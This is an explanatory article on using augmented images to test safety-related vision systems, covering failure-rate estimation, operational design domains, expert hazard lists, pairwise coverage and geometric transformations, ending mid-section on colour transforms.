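# Data augmentation for validating the safety of computer-vision systems

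## What augmented test images are used for

Data augmentation makes new images by transforming real ones. For example, a developer can compute a foggy version of a street photograph taken in clear weather and keep the original annotations, because the pedestrians are still in the same places. Developers have trained image-recognition software on such images since the 1990s. Developers of safety-related vision systems for cars, trains, aircraft and drones also use them for testing. They run a finished system on the altered images and treat its errors as evidence of how it would behave in real fog. That evidence is useful only if the altered images represent what the system will encounter in use.

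Testers alter images because real images of difficult conditions are scarce. Hammam, Krishnaswami Sreedhar and colleagues (2024), in *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, note that a company may have to send its recording vehicles to a foggy region to get foggy images, and then pay people to annotate them. Large public collections do not contain enough of them either. *A-BDD* (2024), which presents a set of augmented driving images, reports only about 50 foggy images in BDD100K, a widely used collection of driving footage. That was too few for the planned statistical comparison with clear weather. Jöckel and Kläs (2019), in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, had already concluded that many test sets contain too few poor-quality images, so testers need to add the defects themselves.

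### Images, labels and data sets

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Three zeros give black and three 255s give white. A vision model is a function that takes this grid and returns an answer. A classifier assigns one category to the whole image, a segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, and a detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a category. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers on example images agree with the labels. A label is the correct answer for an image, usually entered by a person.

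A detector's predicted box almost never matches the labelled box exactly, so scoring it requires a rule for what counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for drones, pairs each predicted box with at most one labelled box, starting with the best overlap and requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. An unpaired predicted box counts as a false positive, and an unpaired labelled object counts as a false negative.

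Developers divide their labelled images into a training set to fit the model's weights, a validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. (The "validation" in "validation set" does not refer to safety validation.) They use separate sets because a large model can memorise its training images, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. This split relies on all the sets coming from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of image in the same proportions. Hammam and colleagues note that this breaks down for rare conditions, because a developer with a handful of heavy-rain images has to decide which set gets them.

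The operational design domain (ODD) of a system is the stated range of conditions in which it has to work. The deployment distribution is the set of images the system will encounter in use and how often each kind occurs. An ODD may include dense fog without specifying how often it occurs. Existing data sets do not establish these frequencies either. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the pattern of use need not match the data a developer already has, and that it can change after release.

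### An invented example

Consider a pedestrian detector that works from the front camera of a car. The detector, its ODD and all the figures given for it are invented. Its ODD has four factors at three levels each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | day | dusk | night |
| Precipitation | none | light rain | heavy rain |
| Fog | none | moderate | dense |
| Lens | clean | water drops | dirt |

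A condition is a factor at a given level, such as dense fog. The table lists 12 conditions, three for each of four factors, which form 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The developer has many labelled images from dry, clear days with a clean lens, but very few from other combinations.

### Augmented images and simulated ones

The developer could fill the other 80 combinations by augmentation or simulation. Augmentation changes a base image, which is a real photograph from the existing stock. Simulation builds the whole scene in computer graphics, without a base image, using the kind of software that runs video games. Some generative models also produce complete images from a written description. Here, they count as simulation because they don't use a base image either.

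Jöckel and Seifert, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, prefer augmentation to simulation because real photographs keep their natural variation, such as clutter, odd clothing and badly parked vans. The developer then has to justify only the change to the base image. But details of the base image can conflict with that change. Fog added to a sunny street leaves hard shadows on the asphalt unless somebody removes them, and pedestrians photographed in dry weather carry no umbrellas when rain is added. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) notes that augmented data depend both on the collected data and on assumptions about the truth behind them, while simulated data depend more on the assumptions. Errors in either the collected data or the assumptions can spoil an augmented image.

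### Training with altered images and testing with them

In training, augmentation is meant to improve generalisation, the model's accuracy on images it has not seen. The altered images need not look realistic. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) blended pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so that a picture might be 70% cat and 30% truck. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the method cut one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%. *PixMix* (2021) mixed fractals into training pictures and reported better accuracy and robustness to image corruption. Such unrealistic images help by pushing the model towards smoother or less brittle answers, and their benefit is measured on unaltered test images.

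Test images, unlike training images, have to represent the images that the system will receive in use, and an error rate on half-cat, half-truck pictures doesn't describe any real situation. Zhi and colleagues write, "Useful training data are not necessarily valid test data." Suppose that the developer of the pedestrian detector trains on computed fog and finds that the detector misses fewer people in real fog. The computed fog was useful for training, but it is still unknown whether the miss rate on computed fog equals the miss rate on real fog, because nobody has compared the two.

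Training a model on a transformation can make that transformation unreliable as a test. Jöckel and Seifert warn that if a developer adds rain as identical vertical lines, the model may learn the line pattern. A good score on test images with the same lines would then show only that the model handles those lines, and it might still fail in real rain.

Measuring the benefit of training on synthetic images also requires a sound test. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) defines the benefit as a lower loss on test data from the real distribution. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a circular problem in which people turn to synthetic data because they lack data from the target setting, but without that data they cannot tell whether the synthetic data helped. They see a way out because checking takes fewer real images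 than training, perhaps hundreds rather than thousands. Hammam and colleagues therefore train on augmented images, which frees their scarce real ones for validation and testing. A tester who puts augmented images in the test set loses that safeguard and needs other evidence that the results apply to real images.

During a test, the model stays fixed. *C-DFF* (2026), a method for comparing a model's behaviour on real and simulated road scenes, freezes the weights and preprocessing of the system under test so that any difference in the results comes from the images. This also distinguishes augmented testing from "test-time augmentation", which is part of the deployed system. With this technique, the model receives several altered copies of each incoming image and makes a prediction for each (*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, 2023).

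### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers want either to find failures, so that they can repair them or restrict the ODD, or to estimate how often the system will fail in use. Software engineers call the first debug testing and the second operational testing, terms that *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) traces to Frankl and colleagues. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) places a third task between the two, finding the most likely failure, and links acceptance and certification to estimating the probability of failure.

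Testers can use unusual images to find failures. If a detector misses a pedestrian at dusk in dense fog behind a dirty lens, the tester has found a weakness, even if that scene is rare. But the object must still be recognizable in the image. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the model only if the change preserves the picture's category. If the fog is so thick that no pedestrian remains visible, a miss is not evidence of a fault in the detector's software.

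Estimating a system's accuracy places stricter requirements on the test images than finding failures does, because passes count as well as failures. A thousand passes in easy fog are little evidence of how the system performs in hard fog. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes the usual choice as between unrepresentative test suites that expose many failures and representative ones that expose few. Its proposed method, DeepEST, found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. DeepEST selects each image with a known probability from a pool of real operational data, favouring difficult images, and then corrects the average for that preference. The correction relies on the selection probabilities, which augmented images don't have.

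The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is an open-source library for altering test images. Its documentation page *Validation and Trust* (2026) recommends the toolkit for identifying potential failure modes, but rules it out for precise predictions of real-world performance and for regulatory certification.

### The failure rate

Let $f$ be the system under test, $x$ an image and $y$ its label. The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is 1 if the system fails on the image and 0 if it does not. For the pedestrian detector, say that it fails when at least one labelled pedestrian has no matching box with an IoU of 0.5 or more. (A fuller rule would count false alarms too.) With $Q$ for the deployment distribution, the failure rate is the expected loss

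$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

which is simply the share of images in use on which the system fails. If the tester could draw real images at random from $Q$, the share of failures among them would estimate $R_Q$, apart from sampling error.

An augmented test draws from elsewhere. The tester takes base images from an existing stock $B$, and picks transformations $t$, with their severities, according to some scheme $T$ of the tester's own. The test therefore estimates

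$$R_A(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B,\;t\sim T}\,[\ell(f(t(x)),y_t)],$$

where $y_t$ is the label, kept or adjusted after the change. Augmented images are cheap, so the tester can make a million of them and pin down $R_A$ very exactly. The gap between $R_A$ and $R_Q$ stays where it was.

Sorting the images by combination of conditions shows where the gap comes from. Let combination $c$ make up a share $q_c$ of deployment and a share $a_c$ of the augmented set, and let the system fail on a fraction $r_c$ of the real images of $c$ and on a fraction $s_c$ of the augmented ones. Then

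$$R_A-R_Q=\sum_c (a_c-q_c)\,r_c+\sum_c a_c\,(s_c-r_c).$$

The left-hand sum is the error from wrong proportions, and the right-hand sum is the error from images that are harder or easier than real ones. The two errors can have opposite signs and cancel, so an augmented test may give the right overall rate by luck.

### Four ways to misrepresent deployment

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts two of the several meanings of "representative". A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can cover the population, with every group present in any proportion. Coverage is enough for debug testing. For estimating a failure rate, a test set is representative if its results match those on the deployment distribution within a stated error, and an augmented set can fail to meet this standard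 in four ways.

A test set that lacks a condition found in use can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose that, considering fog alone, 95% of the images a detector processes in use have no fog, 4% have moderate fog and 1% have dense fog, with failure rates of 1%, 5% and 30% respectively. The true failure rate is 1.45%. A test set without dense fog, but otherwise in proportion, gives 1.16%, which leaves out the worst condition in the ODD. Scene contents can be missing too. Zhi and colleagues audited a synthetic set of drone images and found pedestrian labels in 81.25% of the real images of illegal parking but in none of the synthetic ones.

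*The frequency is wrong.* If the tester makes equal numbers of images at each fog level, as is natural when images are easy to make, the test gives 12%, about eight times the true rate, even though every image is perfect. Weighting each level by its real share corrects this, but the tester has to know that share. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the real distribution as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the result. Frequencies can also be wrong for properties that a list of weather conditions would not cover, such as object size. In the drone audit, a quarter of the labelled objects in each real collection counted as small, by construction,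 but only 0.35% of those in the synthetic water-rescue images did.

Changing one factor at a time leaves most combinations untested. A tester who starts from the clear day gets nine combinations, the clear day itself and eight departures from it. These include all 12 conditions but leave out 72 of the 81 combinations. The tester can't infer the missing results from the nine available because effects interact. In an example from Jöckel and Seifert, a steamed-up lens brightens the picture much more by day than at night.

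Even if every combination appears in its true proportion, the augmented images may not look like the real condition to the detector. If computed dense fog is too thin and the detector fails on 10% of it, but would fail on 30% of real dense fog, the test gives an overall failure rate of 1.25% instead of 1.45%. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had three commercial AI models judge augmented bad-weather images alongside real ones. Depending on the judge, they accepted between 44% and 76% of the augmented images and between 92% and 99% of the real ones. Many augmented images therefore still look visibly different from real ones, but these judgments don't measure $s_c-r_c$, because an image can look artificial and be as hard for the detector as a real one, or look perfect and be easier.

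## Choosing test conditions with domain experts

An operational design domain (ODD) is too general for a programmer to work out from it which images to make. For example, an ODD of public roads in Germany at any time of day or year includes heavy rain, low sun and mud on the lens, but doesn't name them. Before anyone alters an image, a team has to break the ODD into conditions, divide each condition into levels, and match each level to an image transformation and its severity. Any condition the team overlooks will be missing from every later result.

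### The Fraunhofer framework for traffic signs

Jöckel and Kläs developed this procedure for a program that recognises traffic signs on German roads. Other software cuts a small picture out of the camera image, and the program has to name the sign in it.

Drawing on the literature and their own experience, experts first list the quality deficits, meaning anything that makes the image worse. They then sort the deficits by where they arise: on the object (such as a traffic sign), in the context around it, or in the sensor. *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, 2019) presents transformations for seven of these deficits.

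| Level | Deficits on the list | Deficits with a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | damage, graffiti, stickers, faded colour, dirt, water, snow | dirt |
| Context | darkness, rain, snow, haze, heat shimmer, shadows, objects in front of the sign | darkness, rain |
| Sensor | dirt, drops, snow or steam on the lens, noise, glare, backlight, motion blur, poor focus, wrong colours, compression errors | dirt on the lens, steam on the lens, backlight, motion blur |

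To show a broken sign, a program has to delete part of the sign and fill the gap with a believable background. Jöckel and colleagues left that to future work, along with branches that hang in front of a sign. So even when experts name a condition, a test may leave it out because nobody can generate images of it yet.

The team next identifies the factors that determine when each deficit occurs and how strong it is. For traffic signs, these were position, weather, time, lighting and the speed of the car. Jöckel and Kläs arrange the factors in a graph, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Time influences weather and traffic, for example, and position determines whether the road runs through a town, a wood or a tunnel. The team then needs conditional probabilities for these influences, such as the chance that the temperature exceeds 30 °C at a given place at 3 p.m. on day 143 of the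 year. Many of these can be obtained from the German weather service's historical records and the public map OpenStreetMap. Where no records exist, as for the amount of dirt on signs, experts have to estimate the probabilities.

To make a test image, the software samples a time at which people drive, then a place with traffic at that time, then weather that fits both. These context values determine which deficits appear in the image and how strong they are. The software then adds the deficits to an unused base image and stores the result with the context values and simulated readings from the car's other sensors, such as a GPS position with a standard error of about 8 metres. Testers can later use this metadata to sort failures by condition.

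Because the software samples the context values together, rain should coincide with darkness about as often as it does in the weather records, and snow should not appear in a July heatwave. This gives a better basis for estimating a failure rate than equal numbers of every condition. But in 2019 Jöckel and Kläs had not yet established which rain setting best represents 4 mm of rainfall. If the simulated rain is too light, the test set will have the right share of 4 mm images, but all of them will be too easy. They also left open whether an added deficit affects the model as much as a natural one does.

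A later study, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), applied nine deficits to 1,307 series of pictures, each showing one sign as a car approaches it. Each series had a single setting, based on historical weather and street data, so the weather stayed the same throughout the series.

### Order and dependence between transformations

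Several deficits often occur together, and the result depends on the order in which a program adds them. The framework starts with the object, followed by the context and then the sensor, which is the order in which light meets them. Jöckel and Seifert give the example of a program that adds dirt to the lens before it adds rain. The streaks of rain then appear in front of the dirt, although the dirt is nearer to the camera.

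A correct order is not enough, because one deficit can change how another looks. Traffic signs have a reflective coating, so at night a sign lights up in the headlights while the background stays dark. Dirt weakens the reflection. Jöckel and colleagues handle this with a reflection mask, a map of the pixels that reflect light. The mask starts as the outline of the sign, the dirt transformation lowers its values where it puts dirt, and the darkness transformation brightens only what the mask still marks as reflective. Each transformation passes the altered image and the mask on to the next one, which also receives the original image and information about the other deficits. The look of steam on the lens depends on darkness too. (When Jöckel and Seifert tried to reproduce the combination of darkness, dirt and steam with ChatGPT, they did not get the result they expected.)

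Developers need to take the same care with the pedestrian detector from the running example. They have to add rain and fog to the image before adding water drops on the lens. Fog at night also looks different from fog by day because headlights and street lamps light it from within, so evenly darkening a daytime fog image won't reproduce it.

A physically motivated order also limits the number of tests. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), which presents a method for testing combinations of image changes, gives the example of three changes with six levels each, where the lowest level means no change. This produces 216 tests if the order is fixed and 916 if every order counts as a separate test.

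### Guide words for finding hazards

The Fraunhofer list depends on what its contributors happened to think of or had read about. Engineers in the chemical industry have long used a more systematic method called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis. They divide a plant into parts, list each part's parameters, such as flow or temperature, and apply a fixed set of guide words to every parameter, including "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each pair, they ask what the deviation would mean and what harm it could do.

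Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision in 2015. Their "plant" is the path of the light. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, strikes objects and reaches the camera, where optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything along this path that loses information the algorithm needs. They divided the path into seven locations with 52 parameters in total. The medium, for instance, has transparency, colour, texture, wave properties and particles. With 17 guide words this gave 884 pairs to examine. Four of the resulting entries, slightly shortened, show the pattern:

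| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Several objects | Reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Several objects | Position | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The system confuses one object with another |
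| Camera optics | Aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the outline of the aperture | The system takes the outline for an object |

Someone listing kinds of weather would probably not think of the last entry. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis over the course of a year. At least three people examined each location, first separately and then together. The final list has 947 entries, more than the number of pairs, because one pair can have several meanings.

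Guide words would also add test conditions for the pedestrian detector that are missing from the developer's table of 12. Applying "spatial aperiodic" to the transparency of the air suggests a bank of fog that hides one pedestrian but not the next. Applying "temporal periodic" to a light source suggests flickering street lamps.

A team doesn't need all 947 entries. Six experts reviewed them for stereo vision, which calculates distance using two cameras. They rejected 552 entries as irrelevant, could not decide on 106 from the test images alone, and kept 289. They then looked for these 289 hazards in three public test sets. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained the most, 76 (26%). Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three sets. Augmentation can supply some of these, since it can simulate medium effects such as fog and sensor effects such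 as lens dirt.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards make errors more likely. They outlined the areas that contained a hazard and ran six stereo algorithms on the images. Depending on the algorithm and the test set, the error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. The KITTI figures are unreliable because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances had no reading for more than 60% of the pixels inside the outlines. A follow-up with nine algorithms, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), again found that images with hazards tend to be the difficult ones. Both results are evidence that the listed hazards are real difficulties, but they don't show how many difficulties the list lacks, because the experts marked only what was on it.

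### Testing pairs of levels

Longer lists of factors produce more combinations than anyone can test. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) describes a street-crossing scene with 11,520 combinations of ten factors, including time of day, haze, the state of the road and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. Its model of roads and lanes has 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations.

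Combinatorial testing, an established method for ordinary software, relaxes the requirement to test every combination. Pairwise testing requires every level of each factor to occur at least once with every level of each other factor. One test contains many such pairs, so a small set of tests can contain them all. The justification comes from case studies of conventional software, including medical and spacecraft programs, which found that many errors involve only one or two factors.

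The pedestrian detector has four factors, which form six pairs of factors. Each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels, so there are 54 pairs of levels to cover. Nine tests are enough:

| Test | Light | Precipitation | Fog | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | none | none | clean |
| 2 | day | light rain | moderate | water drops |
| 3 | day | heavy rain | dense | dirt |
| 4 | dusk | none | moderate | dirt |
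| 5 | dusk | light rain | dense | clean |
| 6 | dusk | heavy rain | none | water drops |
| 7 | night | none | dense | water drops |
| 8 | night | light rain | none | dirt |
| 9 | night | heavy rain | moderate | clean |

Each test contains six pairs, so nine is the fewest tests that can cover all 54 pairs, and each pair occurs exactly once. A test describes a combination of conditions, which the developer still has to apply to many base images. The nine tests cover only 11% of the 81 possible combinations. Changing one factor at a time also takes nine tests but covers only 30 of the 54 pairs.

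Choosing tests at random is less efficient. For the street-crossing scene, Gladisch and colleagues obtained full pairwise coverage with 21 tests from PICT, an open-source tool. With 21 random tests, they missed about 28 of the 321 pairs on average. They still missed about three with 50 random tests, and needed around 100 to reach full coverage in most runs. They used random draws to imitate ordinary data collection, in which cars drive around and record.

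### Measuring coverage of pairs, triples and more

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a general measure called $k$-projection coverage. Take any set $\Delta$ of $k$ factors and any combination $v$ of their levels. Let $n_{\Delta,v}$ be the number of test images that show $v$, and $w_{\Delta,v}$ the number that the experts require. The coverage is

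$$\mathrm{cov}_k=\frac{\sum_{|\Delta|=k}\sum_{v}\min(n_{\Delta,v},\,w_{\Delta,v})}{\sum_{|\Delta|=k}\sum_{v}w_{\Delta,v}}.$$

Because of the minimum in the numerator, images beyond the required number don't count, so a thousand images of clear days can't make up for having none of foggy nights. Experts give each level a weight, and the required number of images for a combination of levels is normally the product of their weights. If night has weight 3 and dense fog has weight 2, the test set needs at least six images of dense fog at night. The weights reflect how important a condition is, not necessarily how often it occurs in use.

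If every weight is 1, the two sets of nine tests compare as follows:

| $k$ | Items to cover | One factor at a time | Pairwise set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single levels) | 12 | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| 2 (pairs) | 54 | 30 (56%) | 54 (100%) |
| 3 (triples) | 108 | 28 (26%) | 36 (33%) |
| 4 (full combinations) | 81 | 9 (11%) | 9 (11%) |

A claim of "100% coverage" therefore means little without the value of $k$. Small values keep the work manageable when there are many factors. Twenty factors with three levels each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (They have 30,780 triples. Cheng and colleagues print 10,260, apparently because they multiplied by 9 where the formula requires 27.)

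Some combinations cannot occur, and experts write rules to exclude them. In the street-crossing scene, one rule is that a wet or icy road always reflects light. This rule removes 2,304 of the 11,520 combinations but only two pairs of conditions. Several rules together can also exclude a pair that none of them excludes alone. Cheng and colleagues find these pairs by checking whether at least one full combination contains the pair and breaks no rule.

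Suppose that the pedestrian detector's camera sits outside the car, and the experts decide that its lens can't stay clean in heavy rain. That rules out the pair "heavy rain, clean lens" and the nine combinations that contain it, including test 9. The developer can't just delete test 9, because several permitted pairs, such as heavy rain at night, appear in no other test. Two new tests have to replace it, which makes ten in total. A mistaken rule is harder to notice than a missing test. If a water-repellent coating does keep the lens clean in heavy rain, the test set contains no images of that situation, but the coverage is still calculated as 100%.

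### Failures that pairwise tests miss

The pairwise set includes dusk with dense fog (test 5), dense fog with a dirty lens (test 3) and dusk with a dirty lens (test 4), but no test combines all three conditions. A detector that fails only when all three occur together would therefore pass every test. The case studies of conventional software don't establish whether vision models often fail this way, so that would have to be measured.

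Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, examined models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the picture, for instance by blurring it, and added typing errors to the question. They ran all 400 combinations of these changes for every question, so they knew which questions a model failed in some combination despite withstanding every picture change and every typing error separately. For two Qwen models, 25 tests that covered every pair of factor levels found only 53% and 57% of these questions. The same number of tests, starting with the strongest settings, found 65% and 68%. Tests chosen according to where other models had failed found about 80%.

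Half of the factors in that experiment concern text, so the percentages don't apply to a pedestrian detector. The ranking is still a reason not to rely on pair coverage to find failures. Testing only the most severe settings also missed failures, since 11% to 14% of the questions that passed at maximum strength failed in another combination.

Arif and colleagues instead run the tests with at most two changes and train a second model to predict the results for three or four changes at once. In the four-factor example, they would run 33 tests (the clear day, 8 single changes and 24 double ones) and predict the other 48. On five classification tasks, the predicted average accuracy was off by less than 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the system under test. Average accuracy can be high even if the system does badly on one combination, so a safety team would still want to run the combinations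 it worries about most.

Neither method selects test conditions in the proportions found in deployment. Dense fog appears in three of the nine pairwise tests but in 1% of the images in the invented deployment. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) demonstrates, with an object detector, the errors that can arise when testers calculate pass rates from a combinatorial selection. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers such results invalid without statistical information about the system's operating environment.

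*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) shows one way to combine the two requirements, following the coverage objectives of the European aviation regulator EASA. It first checks whether the data match the distribution in the operational design domain, and only then whether all the required combinations are present. The order matters because adding data to correct the distribution also changes which combinations the data contain.

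### What an expert list can miss

All these measures compare a test set with a list, but none compares the list with deployment. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues that make these comparisons separately. One measures how much of the ODD a set of recorded driving scenarios covers, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits into the catalogue of scenario types.

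Tests of the pedestrian detector can achieve full pairwise coverage and still miss low sun, which is not among the 12 listed conditions. Further tests from the list will not reveal the detector's failures in low sun, however frequent they are. People who make such lists acknowledge this limit. Cheng and colleagues call the experts' criteria "incomplete", and Gladisch and colleagues require a test set to contain all *known* relevant effects.

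Experts can also name the right condition but give it the wrong range. If they set "heavy rain" at 30 mm an hour, the tests will miss a cloudburst of 60 mm an hour. A level can also be too broad. "Moderate fog" may include visibilities at which the detector works well and others at which it fails, so one test at that level reveals little. Wiesbrock proposes that experts keep dividing the conditions until they can assume that the system behaves uniformly within each one, but that assumption also needs testing.

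Joint frequencies are harder to estimate than single ones. Suppose that dense fog appears in 1% of the images in use and night in 20%. If the two were independent, foggy nights would make up 0.2% of the images. If four-fifths of the dense fog occurs at night, they make up 0.8%, even though the single frequencies are the same. A long list of conditions has too many combinations to write down a probability for each. Wiesbrock therefore asks experts only for the frequency of each condition and a description of how the conditions depend on one another, then uses software to calculate the probabilities of the combinations. His main example is obstacle detection for automatic trains. The method makes the estimates easier to write down and revise, but the dependencies still come from experts unless somebody has measured them.

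Some conditions are missing from the base images, and no transformation on the list can add them. In bad weather, people run, look down or walk in the road because the pavement is icy, and photographs from dry days show none of this. Other gaps are unrelated to weather. Gladisch and colleagues checked Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, for pairs of object types that appear together or separately. Its validation pictures covered 82.9% of the pairs and contained no tunnels, so adding rain and fog to them would still leave tunnels untested. The traffic-sign framework has a narrower limit of this kind. Its base images show signs that other software has already cut out, so it can't test whether the car would have found the sign.

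The most direct way to check an expert list for gaps would be to collect failures from systems in use and count how many fit an entry on the list. Jöckel and Kläs, Zendel and colleagues, and Gladisch and colleagues do not report such a comparison for their lists, so their papers give no figure for how much the lists leave out.

A written list of test conditions is useful because other people can inspect and correct it. When test data come from undirected driving, nobody can tell which conditions the team considered and rejected and which it never thought of. Zendel and colleagues published their checklist, called it unfinished and asked for additions, including lessons from systems already in operation. By Zendel's 2023 dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries.

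Adding a factor to an existing test plan may require few new tests. Gladisch and colleagues had 420 pairwise tests for their model of roads and lanes when they added road-surface friction as a factor with four levels. Because all the earlier tests had assumed normal friction, they needed 63 new ones to restore full pairwise coverage. When they instead assigned friction levels to the old tests at random, they needed one extra test in one of ten trials and none in the others. It therefore helps to vary and record image properties that are not yet on the list of factors. To find out which factors are missing, a team needs data from the field. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) offers a statistical framework for estimating how much of deployment lies in conditions that the existing data barely support.

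## Geometric, colour, noise, blur and weather transformations

To test a vision system on simulated dense fog, a programmer has to express the fog as a calculation on pixel values, with a number that sets its strength. In the classical approach, the programmer writes this calculation by hand, using geometry, optics or knowledge of the camera, instead of training a model to imitate foggy pictures. The result can represent real conditions only if the formula describes how the condition changes an image and the number comes from a measurement in the ODD. Some transformations can meet both requirements, but others have a strength setting that doesn't correspond to any measurable quantity.

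The worked examples again use the invented pedestrian detector. Its camera has a 6 mm lens and sensor pixels 5 micrometres wide, which gives a focal length of 1,200 pixels. A person 1.7 m tall therefore appears 102 pixels tall from 20 m away.

### Geometric transformations

A geometric transformation moves pixels and leaves their colours alone. An affine map sends the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&e\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}s_u\\s_v\end{pmatrix}.$$

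Depending on the six numbers, it shifts, stretches, slants or rotates the picture, and parallel lines stay parallel. For a rotation by the angle $\theta$, $a=e=\cos\theta$, $b=-\sin\theta$ and $c=\sin\theta$. A perspective map has two more numbers, which let parallel lines converge:

$$u'=\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1},\qquad v'=\frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}.$$

These maps simulate a camera that points in a slightly different direction, because it is mounted crookedly or because the car leans in a bend or dips when it brakes. A perspective map reproduces a turn of the camera exactly, except for the strips at the edge that the original picture didn't contain. It can't reproduce a camera in a new place, such as the cab of a lorry, because near objects would then shift more than distant ones, and things hidden behind them would come into view.

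The developer can easily measure the range of camera angles by checking the mounting angle on a sample of finished cars and using a motion sensor to record how much the cars lean and dip during normal driving. If nearly all the readings are within 3 degrees, a failure at 30 degrees is irrelevant to how the system will be used.

Rotation causes an unexpected problem with labels. A detector's boxes are upright, so after rotating the picture the program has to fit a new upright box to each object. It usually knows only the old box, not the object's outline. The common solution is to rotate the old box and draw an upright box around its four corners. For a pedestrian's box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, rotated by 10 degrees, this gives

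$$40\cos10°+100\sin10°\approx57,\qquad 100\cos10°+40\sin10°\approx105.$$

The new box has about 50% more area than the old one, although the pedestrian is no bigger. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, call this the Largest Box method and found it in many widely used programs. It guarantees that the box contains the object, but detectors are scored on how well their boxes overlap with the labels. Kalra and colleagues propose fitting the new box around the largest ellipse that fits into the old one, which gives about 43 by 99 pixels here. If the pedestrian fills that ellipse, a perfect detection has an IoU of 0.71 with the Largest Box label. It still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, but the loose label alone accounts for more than half of the permitted error.

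The ellipse is a guess about the object's shape and can be too small. When annotators have outlined the objects pixel by pixel, the program can rotate the outline and obtain the exact box. Without outlines, keeping the rotation small limits the error. Kalra and colleagues cite a recommendation to rotate by no more than 3 degrees with the Largest Box method. At 3 degrees, the example box grows by 15%.

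Rotation also changes the picture slightly in ways unrelated to camera angle. *Choosing Augmentations for Model Generalization*, a guide to the image-transformation library Albumentations, explains that a 90-degree turn only rearranges pixels, whereas most other angles blur the picture a little because they require averaging neighbouring pixels. A tester can measure this blur by rotating an image and then rotating it back.

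Mirroring has no strength to measure, so the tester has to decide whether the mirrored image can occur in use. A mirrored German street scene shows traffic on the left and shop signs with reversed lettering. If the ODD covers only Germany, the detector will never receive such an image in use. Mirroring can also change the correct label, as when a "turn left" sign becomes "turn right". Albumentations lists directional signs as an exception to its general advice that horizontal flips are safe.

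Cropping simulates a narrower field of view or a person partly outside the image. The program clips the bounding boxes at the new edge, and the tester needs a rule for handling people who are almost entirely cropped out, such as when only an elbow remains. Enlarging a crop to the original image size makes a pedestrian look closer but doesn't add the detail that a nearby pedestrian would have.

### Brightness, contrast, gamma and hue

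Colour transformations don't move objects, so bounding boxes stay correct. They calculate a new value from each pixel value $I$ and clip the result to the range 0 to 255.

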